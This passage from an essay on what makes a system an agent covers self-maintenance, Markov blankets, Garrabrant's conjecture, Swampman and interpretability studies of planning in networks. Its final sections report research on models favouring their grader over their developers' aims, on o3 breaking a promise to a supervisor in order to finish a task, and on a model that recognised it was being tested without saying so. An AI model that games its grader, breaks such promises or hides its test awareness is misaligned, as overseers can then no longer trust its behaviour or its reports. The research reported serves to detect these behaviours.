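One reply is that parents and offspring together form a larger organisation that maintains itself. This explains why the behaviour exists, but it assigns the norm to the lineage, whereas the octopus guarding the eggs is an individual. A second reply appeals to what evolution selected her behaviour for, but that would make the norm depend on her history. A third reply is that an agent must maintain itself, but not everything it does has to contribute to that. This fits the octopus well, but we can then no longer identify her goal from her self-maintenance, which was the reason for requiring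 agents to maintain themselves.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't limit self-maintenance to metabolism. They think habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices might also sustain themselves and have norms of their own. A smoking habit, for instance, might keep itself going even as it harms the body. Someone who dies for a cause might be preserving their identity as a believer. This makes the theory much more plausible as an account of people, but also harder to refute. If any pattern that tends to continue can be the "self", pursuing almost any lasting goal will count as self-maintenance.

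Companies are difficult for similar reasons. A company replaces its staff, machines and buildings, and pays for them with money that the staff and machines help to earn. That looks like closure, and Barandiaran and colleagues' definition seems to allow for it. Mossio and Bich are stricter. They allow that ecosystems might achieve closure but think closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

Suppose some investors set up a company to build one bridge and then close down. The company finds new suppliers, works around floods and renegotiates its loans in order to finish the bridge. If it delayed finishing for years to stay in business, it would be failing. It has to survive until the bridge is done, but only so that it can finish the job. Whether or not we call the company an agent, its goal is not to maintain itself.

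### Counting the information that survival depends on

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure how much a system depends on information about its environment to stay in existence. They scramble the statistical correlation between the system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate how well the system maintains itself over a chosen length of time. Information counts as meaningful to the system only if losing it would change that result.

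They give three examples. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be about as likely to survive the next hour. But if birds that had hidden food for the winter were moved to random forests, they couldn't find their stores, and more of them would die. The birds therefore have a lot of meaningful information, while the rocks and hurricanes have very little. A candle flame is presumably like the hurricane, since it burns just as well in one still room as in another.

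Their numerical model has five locations in a row, with food equally likely to be at any of them. An animal starts at location 3, knows where the food is and heads towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one step of the food. Suppose it dies if it doesn't eat.

The animal has log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food, and it always survives. Now scramble all of this information, so that the animal heads for a random location. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, which happens 60% of the time, it is already close enough to eat. If the food is at 1, the animal finds it only by heading for 1 or 2, which it does two times in five, and the same goes for food at 5. Its chance of survival is therefore

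0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

The information is worth 24 percentage points of survival. But not all of it matters, because the animal can eat at once whether the food is at 2, 3 or 4. One can scramble the differences between those three locations without putting the animal at any risk. What remains is the distinction between "at 1", "at 5" and "somewhere in the middle":

2 × 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 5 + 0.6 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.6) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits

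So about 59% of the animal's information is meaningful. Any further scrambling would sometimes make it starve.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use entropy instead of the chance of survival. A living thing occupies a tiny fraction of the states that its matter could be in, so a system that could be in any of a very wide range of states is almost certainly dead. Entropy can be used for any system, but low entropy doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same one. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

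They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of meaningful information. Agency then comes in degrees, and an observer could look for agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize this amount. The measure requires no assumptions about internal representations, and it applies both to information a system has stored and to information it picks up, as a bacterium does while swimming.

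The measure gives odd results for systems with goals other than survival. Scrambling the correlation between a thermostat and its room would disrupt the room's temperature, but the thermostat would last just as long. If staying charged counts as survival, a cleaning robot's memory of where its charger is would be meaningful information, but its map of the dirty carpet would not. The robot would then be an agent when it recharges but not when it cleans. The octopus's information about her eggs may even have a negative value, since she might live longer without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative values to capture misrepresentation, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it, but the octopus isn't making that kind of mistake.

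They acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to measure a system's continued existence. They defend this choice by saying that a system pursuing almost any goal over time must continue to exist to do well. That is also true of the bridge company until it finishes, but it shows only that survival is a common means to goals, not that goals come from it.

### Is a statistical boundary enough?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much more general link between persistence and agency, known as the free energy principle. It relies on the idea of a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used this term for a set of variables that screens off one part of a statistical model from the rest. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside:

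P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

In a thermostat, the blanket might consist of the sensor's reading and the heater's output. If you know the sensor reads "too cold", finding out the room's exact temperature won't help you predict what the switch will do. Friston divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

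In "Life as we know it" (2013), Friston argued that if a system has a Markov blanket and keeps returning to the same range of states, one can describe its internal states as inferring what is outside and its active states as keeping its sensory states unsurprising. Free energy is an upper limit on this surprise. On the boldest reading, anything that has a blanket and persists is a simple agent, even if it doesn't make its own parts.

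Many things qualify under this reading. Even some supporters of the principle, such as Michael Kirchhoff and his colleagues, think two pendulums swinging from the same beam can have blankets. They call a system autonomous only if it can also anticipate the results of its actions.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more basic objection in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022). They distinguish Pearl's blankets, which are features of a model, from Friston's, which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and the world. The mathematics concerns Pearl's blankets. Treating the result as a discovery about Friston's mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world, unless one adds assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

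The same thermostat can have different blankets, depending on what the model includes. Suppose the mains supply powers both the switch and a fan in the room. A power cut would affect both, so the sensor and heater would no longer screen the switch off from the room. We would have to add the power supply to the blanket to restore it, although nobody thinks the power supply is part of the thermostat's surface. If the model leaves out power cuts, the original blanket returns.

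Biologists know that a cell's membrane is a real boundary because of what it does, such as controlling which molecules get through, and because the cell keeps rebuilding it. Autopoiesis includes those causal facts in its definition of a boundary, whereas a Markov blanket only requires a pattern of statistical independence. A defender of Markov blankets can say that some models are better than others, and that in a good model of a cell the blanket will coincide with the membrane. Perhaps it will, but the definition of a blanket would still leave out those causal facts.

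### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Many researchers would reject the claim that an agent's goals must be intrinsic. Randall Beer defined an agent as an embodied system that pursues "internal or external goals" by its own actions. Virgo and colleagues treat robots and organisms alike, with an observer deciding what counts as success. The observer may rely on a designer's specification for the robot, or on a biologist's hypothesis about how the organism evolved.

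Suppose two delivery robots have identical controllers. Staff charge the first every night, while the second has to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts. One morning, both have full batteries and find that a bridge on their route has closed. Each uses its map to plan a detour and delivers its parcel. The same internal states cause the same movements in both robots, and changing the stored address would redirect either one. If only the second robot was pursuing the delivery, that difference had no effect on what happened that morning.

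The robots would behave differently once their batteries ran low, and one of them has far more at stake. This difference may well matter to whether a robot can benefit or be harmed, but it is a poor reason to deny that the one with less at stake pursues a goal. People also pursue goals they take on from employers, parents and governments.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some of people's norms come from society, and say that the individual internalises them, succeeds or fails at meeting them, and is in some way affected by the result. They object to calling a system an agent if it only satisfies a norm imposed from outside and is unaffected by whether it succeeds. They want models of agency in which a system's actions affect its ability to keep going. A robot could meet that demand to some degree without making any of its own parts, for instance if it had to earn its electricity by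 delivering parcels.

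## Can the required structure lie in the system's history?

An octopus guards her eggs partly because earlier octopuses that guarded theirs left more offspring. That result can have shaped her behaviour even if she doesn't represent it. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, by which he meant roughly a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The long form of his conjecture, which allows for cases like the octopus, is that if a program behaves like an agent, such architecture must exist in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to your attention.

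A giant look-up table contains no search, but something had to fill in its rows, and perhaps the only way to fill them in well is to search for good actions. If so, the required structure could lie in the table's history. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* instead rules out such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, regardless of where the policy came from.

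Garrabrant mentions the process that draws attention to a program in order to cover a harder case. Suppose a task needs a ten-row table with one of two possible actions in each row. A program of a few lines can print all 1,024 such tables without any information about the task. One of them is the best, but nobody can use it until something picks it out. That takes 10 bits of information, so the search happens when a table is chosen rather than when the program prints it.

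Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, had used similar reasoning about consciousness. He asks where something as improbable as a lookup table that talks like a human would have come from. If its makers calculated the rows from a specification of a human brain, he compares the table to a phone, which can talk about consciousness only because there is a person on the other end. If something deliberately picked the table out of an enormous bin of tables, he thinks whatever picked it was probably conscious.

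Garrabrant wanted something like a theorem. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only agent-like architecture can produce would make the theorem true by definition, and so uninformative. He also saw a possible conflict with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether it behaves in a given way. If agent-like behaviour always coincided with a pattern detectable in the code, such a procedure would exist. Garrabrant thought that a probabilistic claim about a program's whole causal history might avoid this problem.

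### From trained policies to ant colonies

Vojtěch Kovařík started with the simplest claim, that anything with agent-like behaviour physically contains agent-like architecture. He rejected it because of Q-learning, a training method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. He considers the method fairly agent-like, but training leaves behind a fixed policy, which he says works like a large look-up table.

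Kovařík also rejected the idea that there must be agent-like architecture somewhere upstream, because of ant colonies. A colony behaves like an agent but isn't built like one, and he doesn't regard evolution, which produced it, as an agent either. He asked instead whether some "interesting physical structure" must lie upstream, such as a physical process that carries out optimisation.

His Q-learning example may undermine the claim about upstream architecture. Standard Q-learning stores estimates of reward but no model of how the environment responds to actions. If agent-like architecture requires a world model, the training process may lack it too.

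The process upstream can be extremely simple. Suppose a task depends on 100 switches, each with one right setting, and a score shows how many are right. A process that flips each switch once, and flips it back if the score falls, will get them all right after trying 100 flips. It makes no predictions and has no plan. Evolution does something similar, though much less tidily, when ant colonies vary in how they forage and the better-fed ones leave more daughter colonies. This works only because the score gives partial credit. If it showed only whether all 100 switches were right, the process would be no better than guessing.

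Someone asked Kovařík whether evolution was the interesting structure behind the ant colony. He replied that the world's atoms, as they changed until the colony appeared, were certainly a physical structure upstream of it, but that they didn't interest him because he couldn't make sense of them. He suspected that whether a structure is interesting depends on the observer's models. He wanted a test that could show for certain that a system would not behave like an agent. Looking for an interesting past doesn't provide one, since evolution produced oak trees as well as ants.

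### The wasp and her ancestors

Someone who replied to Garrabrant used the digger wasp to ask how far outside a system the architecture can be. In the classic story, the wasp inspects her burrow again every time an experimenter moves her prey. We could say that she isn't an agent, or that she is part of a larger agent, which searched a "world model" made up of the places where her ancestors lived.

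Those places were a model only in the sense that trying a routine there showed what it would do. A planner can reject a bad plan without carrying it out, but selection can remove a bad routine from a line of wasps only after larvae starve. Still, this reading explains the wasp's failure as well as her success. Experimenters presumably didn't interfere with her ancestors, so selection had no chance to favour wasps that could cope with such interference.

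Real wasps behaved less uniformly than the story suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 described moving one wasp's cricket forty times, with the same result each time. But Fabre also found that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw an American wasp do the same. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote the 1963 version that made the story famous among cognitive scientists. He left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

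Fabre's two colonies shared nearly all of their evolutionary history, so he couldn't have used that history to tell which wasps would change their routine and had to test them. A change of routine also doesn't show that a wasp plans, since she might just become less inclined to inspect the burrow right after inspecting it.

### How much information does a target take?

People who replied to Garrabrant argued that a system can't reliably hit a target without information about it. One of them said agent-like behaviour requires information about the world (including how one's actions affect it), some way of using this information to choose actions, and a tendency to carry them out. The information can come from experience or reasoning, or be there from the start, as in a bacterium or a look-up table.

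*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, describes a game in which a system types a string of bits into a terminal and gets a reward if the string matches a password. The system has to start again if it makes a mistake. There are about a million possible 20-bit passwords, so a system that starts with no information and never repeats a guess needs about half a million attempts on average. A policy that always types the right password on the first attempt must contain information from earlier guesses or from someone who knew the password, unless it was lucky.

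Luck quickly becomes a bad explanation as the number of correct choices grows. A random table gets 100 independent two-way choices all right with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>. Suppose you gave a one-in-a-billion chance that a reliable search had produced a particular table, and thought that otherwise its entries were random. After seeing it make all 100 choices correctly, you should think the odds in favour of the search are more than 10<sup>21</sup> to one.

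This calculation works only if you fix the target in advance, because every table succeeds perfectly at doing whatever it does. The list of requirements for agent-like behaviour excludes stars for this reason, since you would choose shining as a star's target only after seeing the star shine. You also need to know how many tables were available. Among 10<sup>31</sup> random tables, about eight would make every choice correctly, and someone who had tested them all could show you one of those. Garrabrant's conjecture covers that case, because the testing and choosing would be part of how the table came to your attention.

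A table could still be correct by pure accident. Kovařík expected such tables to be an especially relevant counterexample. They refute the claim that there must be a search somewhere in a table's history, but not the claim that there almost certainly is one. Yudkowsky replies that in a thought experiment, the philosopher who specifies the lucky table is the source of the improbability. That explains how we came to discuss the table, but no search takes place in the imagined world that contains it. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone really did draw such a table by chance, it would not be conscious.

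### Does the conjecture say anything once evolution counts as search?

If anything that carries information about the environment can be a world model, and any process that provides information about outcomes can be a search, the conjecture amounts to little more than the claim that reliable success is not an accident. One can then treat evolution as the real agent, with survival as its goal, and ignore the wasp's apparent goals. The person who listed the requirements for agent-like behaviour felt the argument was almost trivial, because it made the same point in two ways.

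Even so, the weak version implies that anyone who knows how much selection took place can limit how much of the result could be due to it. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 provides at most about 10 bits of information, so a process that starts with a random table and keeps one of 1,000 random variants in each round is very unlikely to get 100 independent choices right in fewer than ten rounds. The process with the switches gains at most one bit from each comparison, so it needs about 100 comparisons.

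But we can't infer from this whether the finished system searches. Garrabrant wanted to count evolution as agent-like, and suggested that evolution alone might not produce behaviour much more sophisticated than the digger wasp's unless it created something that did its own optimising. If someone proved this, we could infer structure inside a system from sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Nobody has worked out how sophisticated the behaviour would have to be. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead, so great skill at a single game is probably not enough.

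### Is the learning process the agent?

For Kosoy, the agent is whatever does the learning. Commenting on Kovařík's post, she wrote that agency implies being able to learn about an environment and use that knowledge to pursue a goal. A system that can't learn needs built-in knowledge to pursue a goal effectively, and in a complex environment that knowledge is likely to come only from an earlier learning process.

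Kosoy therefore counts Q-learning as an agent but not the fixed policy it produces. She considers AlphaGo a sort of agent with its training loop, which could in principle learn other games, but not with the loop disconnected. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues conclude about a thermostat and its designers. Kosoy also disagrees with Kovařık about evolution, which she considers an agent, though not a very powerful one. She thinks an ant colony is probably slightly agent-like, because it can learn something.

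The password game illustrates what she means. A policy with the password built in and a learner that has found it will both type the same 20 bits. If someone changes the password, the policy will keep typing the old one, while the learner can start guessing again.

Räz describes a similar change in the game where a program defends a wall. After 250 rounds, the attacker starts moving in the opposite direction to the arrow it shows. Programs that gradually forget what they have learned never become quite as reliable as the others, but they recover faster from the change. Suppose someone had stopped one of these programs from learning when it had a 90% chance of responding correctly to the right-pointing arrow. After the change, it would respond correctly to that arrow 10% of the time and never improve. A program that had learned the same things in the same way, but could still learn, would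 improve. The difference comes from what each program can still do, which supports Kosoy's emphasis on learning more than Räz's view that past learning makes a mechanism the system's own.

Requiring learning may still be too strict. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting memories, can see that a door is locked and work out another way into the house. Kosoy could reply that noticing the locked door is a brief form of learning. A network with frozen weights might learn in the same way, by using what it has observed so far. One reply to Alex Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* says that whether such a policy is an agent depends on whether it can learn like this, which is far from obvious.

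Turner recommends calling a trained system a policy until someone has found out how it works. He compares calling it an agent before then to a detective calling a suspect a criminal. Textbooks used the term "agent" as early as 1995, before deep learning, so the term doesn't reflect any discovery about what training produces. He would call a policy's computation agentic if it planned internally to achieve a goal that it represented. So on Turner's view, having the right structure might make something an agent, but being the product of reinforcement learning doesn't.

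### What triggers a movement, and what wired it up

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to explain what history contributes. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) describes a triggering cause as one that an effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause as one that makes a triggering cause have that effect. When a room cools and the heater comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the heater is a structuring cause. If the electrician had connected the thermostat to the lights instead, the same fall in temperature would have switched them on.

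Dretske used this distinction to argue that what an animal's internal states mean can help explain its behaviour. Suppose a nerve cell in a mouse becomes active whenever a bell rings, and the bell rings only when there is cheese on the left. At first the mouse turns at random. When it turns left after the bell, it gets the cheese, and learning strengthens the connection between the cell and that movement. From then on, the bell triggers a left turn. The mouse has this connection because the cell's activity indicated cheese, so what the activity indicated helps explain why the mouse turns left.

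Evolution could have produced the same connection, but Dretske gives learning a special role because selection explains why the population contains mice with the connection, not why this particular mouse has it. Similarly, an audition may explain why everyone in a choir can sing high notes, but not why Anna can. On this view, the trained mouse turns left because of what its internal state means to it, whereas meaning does not explain a wasp's inherited routine in this way.

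Some philosophers object that the real structuring causes are not facts about meaning, because learning depends only on the trials that actually took place. If the bell had nothing to do with the cheese, but the two happened to match in ten trials, the mouse could have acquired the same connection even though the cell indicated nothing. With two equally likely locations, that would happen in about one of every 1,000 such runs. A defender can say that in ordinary cases the bell and the cheese keep matching because one indicates the other. That seems right, but it makes meaning an indirect cause of the learning, through the matches.

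### What a system is for

On Ruth Millikan's account, what something is for, its "proper function", depends on its history and not on what it can do now. Roughly, its function is whatever earlier items of the same type did that explains why there are more of them. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping is what helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Millikan argues that it is hard to account for things that can't perform their functions without appealing to history. A malformed heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, even though its present abilities don't show this.

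This also gives the octopus's egg-guarding a function, producing young, that doesn't depend on her own survival. The function of the wasp's routine is to feed her larvae, and she is failing at this while Fabre keeps moving the cricket. So history can help us choose among the many goals that fit the same behaviour.

A history of selection can't be enough for agency, because a heart has such a history and is not an agent. The theory also implies that a completely new trait has no function of this kind when it first appears, however useful it is.

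### A duplicate with no past

In 1987, Davidson imagined a much more extreme case, in which lightning destroys his body while he is standing in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise Davidson's friends, mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. If Swampman has no beliefs or desires, he has no reasons to act on, so by Davidson's theory nothing he does is intentional.

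It is easy to accept that Swampman can't remember Davidson's father, since Swampman never met him, just as nobody can be divorced without having been married. It is much harder to accept that Swampman has no thoughts at all. If he tries the front door and then walks round to the back, he seems to have noticed that the front door is locked and changed his plan.

Millikan agrees with Davidson that such a replica would have no thoughts. Her *On Swampkinds* connects this to what makes things members of a real kind. Humans resemble one another because of common descent, so we can learn about some people by studying others, whereas Swampman resembles us only by coincidence.

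Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, defends theories that explain meaning by selection as scientific reductions. They tell us what meaning turns out to be, as chemists do for water. We can imagine water that isn't H<sub>2</sub>O, but that doesn't show that the chemists are wrong, and Papineau thinks Swampman is no more of a problem. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, replies that dismissing Swampman as fictitious doesn't work, because one can make a similar objection using only real organisms.

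Others look for a compromise. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* requires only that the structures that carry meaning persist for a suitable causal reason. Swampman may meet this condition, since a structure that formed by chance could persist because of what it does. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers whether to define optimisation by a system's history or by its structure. It finds the historical definition mostly acceptable, even if it implies that Swampman's thoughts refer to nothing, because his existence would take a thermodynamic miracle and the case seems unimportant for AI safety.

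Unlike Swampman, a copy of a trained network works because of the original's training, so it has the right kind of history for Garrabrant's conjecture, even if it fails Räz's learning requirement.

### Is history evidence of agency or part of it?

The Swampman case shows the difference between two claims that are easy to confuse: that a system's history is evidence about whether it is an agent, and that having the right history is part of what it is to be an agent.

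The claim about evidence is well supported. A history of selection explains success that would otherwise be too unlikely to believe, and suggests that a system may fail in conditions that were absent during selection. But we learn less from it about how the system works, since selection can produce a fixed routine as well as a planner. And if we knew everything about how a system worked now, learning about its past wouldn't improve our predictions. Swampman, for example, would respond to a locked door, a closed road or a false rumour just as Davidson would have.

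Agency plausibly requires a history if an agent must have a function, or must have acquired its own way of acting. This is less plausible if being an agent means choosing actions by their predicted results, because Swampman would do that from the moment he appeared. If we changed his belief about which door was open, he would walk to a different one, so his present states would control his movements just as Davidson's had. Someone who denies that he is an agent has to explain why the missing past matters when it makes no difference to how he chooses.

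A look-up table that a planner filled in is the reverse of Swampman, because planning produced the table but plays no part in how it works now.

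## What causal structure has been found inside trained networks?

A trained network may plan or follow a fixed routine. Researchers can't tell which from its training method, so they examine its internal workings and then change what they find.

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and turns those into an output. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as where a piece is on a board. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. A linear probe does very little calculation itself, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in a form that is easy to read.

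But the network may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. The shadows in a photograph of a street contain information about the time of day, for example, even though the camera doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, then check whether the network behaves as if the new answer were true.

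Either method can produce false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the standard statistical methods made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, and even some methods that intervene, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good experiment therefore needs a comparison, such as the same probe on an untrained network, or an equally large change to the activations in a random direction.

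### Networks that keep track of a board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using probes, they could still tell from its activations which squares were empty, black or white. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position.

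Linear probes had done badly at this task. Neel Nanda and others later found that these probes worked well when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. So a probe may fail only because researchers described the information differently from the way the network stores it.

The Othello network has something like a representation of the board, but whether that counts as a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it only for information that predicts the effect of each action, which a record of the current position doesn't provide. The network also didn't select moves to win, since its training rewarded it for predicting legal moves, good or bad.

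Richens and colleagues also worry that this kind of intervention is circular. The test requires a network to adapt its behaviour sensibly whenever someone changes its picture of the world. But according to Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, a system that makes good decisions after every such change must have a causal world model. Anyone who assumes that the network will adapt sensibly has therefore already assumed that it has a causal world model, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

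The experiments still have value despite this worry, because their results could have gone the other way. Li and colleagues tested whether the network would respond correctly to a flipped piece rather than assuming it would. The worry matters more when an intervention fails. If the network had predicted nonsense, it might have had no representation of the board, or it might have had one but been unable to process activations unlike any it had produced before.

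Researchers train a probe on labels they have chosen themselves, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by recovering a model from a system's choices alone. However, their method can miss knowledge that a system has but uses badly.

### A network that learned to plan

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. The network has three layers and goes through three rounds of internal computation before each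 move.

Networks of this type solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving, which suggests planning, but a complicated set of habits might have the same effect. Bush and colleagues say a network is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They guessed that the network would store its plans square by square. So they used one set of probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later step onto it and from which direction, and another to predict whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board itself, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

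Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

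To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They altered its activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the first step of the long route was marked as planned. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size to the activations.

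| Where they intervened | Network's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes to the network's own route varied widely in success rate depending on the direction chosen, so those averages are a rough guide. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random changes there almost never worked. The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, so the network had to find the rest. In the examples they show, its internal plan changed along with its behaviour.

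The timing is also consistent with the network using its plans. Early in training, it began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when probes could reliably decode those plans.

This is good evidence for two of the three conditions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network seems to detect a problem and change its plan. The plans also often contained mistakes, such as a missing step. The interventions changed the network's route but not its goal, so they don't show whether it represents the goal separately from its plans. The network had only ever had one kind of goal, and the targets were visible on the board. Wentworth hoped to find a search process that takes in a goal but otherwise interacts little with the rest of the network. That wasn't found here either, since the plan could be read from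 all three layers.

Even so, the result weakens the common argument that a frozen policy such as AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive because no search program is attached to it. The Sokoban network has no search program either. Bush and colleagues also mention evidence from 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead. Researchers therefore need to test whether a network searches, because they can't tell from its design.

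### Looking ahead in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word or part of a word at a time, chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it".

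Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. So the model had selected the final word early, and that selection affected the words before it. This is modest planning. It covers only a few words, and the experiment doesn't show the model predicting how several possible lines would turn out and comparing them.

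Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) later looked for a more general store of thoughts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they identified a small set of internal patterns that a model can report on, change when asked, and use in reasoning. Each pattern corresponds to a word that the model is ready to use but may never write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that this set emerged during training without anyone designing it. By measuring and altering the patterns, the researchers found reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output.

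Information that a model can use for several purposes is more like a planner's single stored fact than a table's many separate entries. But a system that only answers questions could also use a shared store of concepts, so finding one doesn't show that the system has a goal.

The readings are also imperfect. The first version of the method averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version that discards the noisiest measurements and filters out spurious words. They found that it more reliably identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which implies that the first version missed some of them.

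Another method translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, but the researchers used the method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and didn't mention it, and they confirmed these findings by other methods.

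The 2026 finding closest to a represented goal concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model distinguished tasks whose scoring was easy to cheat from those whose scoring was hard to cheat, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, but it could have done so by providing useful information, without a high score being the model's goal.

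### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about the results of its actions and observed what it did, rather than looking for a goal in its activations. This helps distinguish a model that aims to please its grader from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

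The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a world where the grader rewards one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Stating in the model's instructions what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may not treat the statement as true, or may recognise a test and choose whatever makes it look good.

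The "somebody else" is there because of an early failure. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model that cared only about users might likewise follow a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. Making the grader's preference conflict with the users' rules out this explanation.

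For each comparison they made two versions of the model, with the preferences swapped. If *f* is some behaviour, such as using single quotation marks in code, the measure is

gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* and the other party opposes it − rate of *f* when the preferences are reversed

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most of their results, the researchers used an odds-based version of the gap, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

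Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model aimed to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to an existing preference for the grader that the training had to overcome. That is plausible, since the training had increased the model's preference for users, but it makes the check less conclusive.

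They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against European law, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

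In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
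|---|---|---|---|
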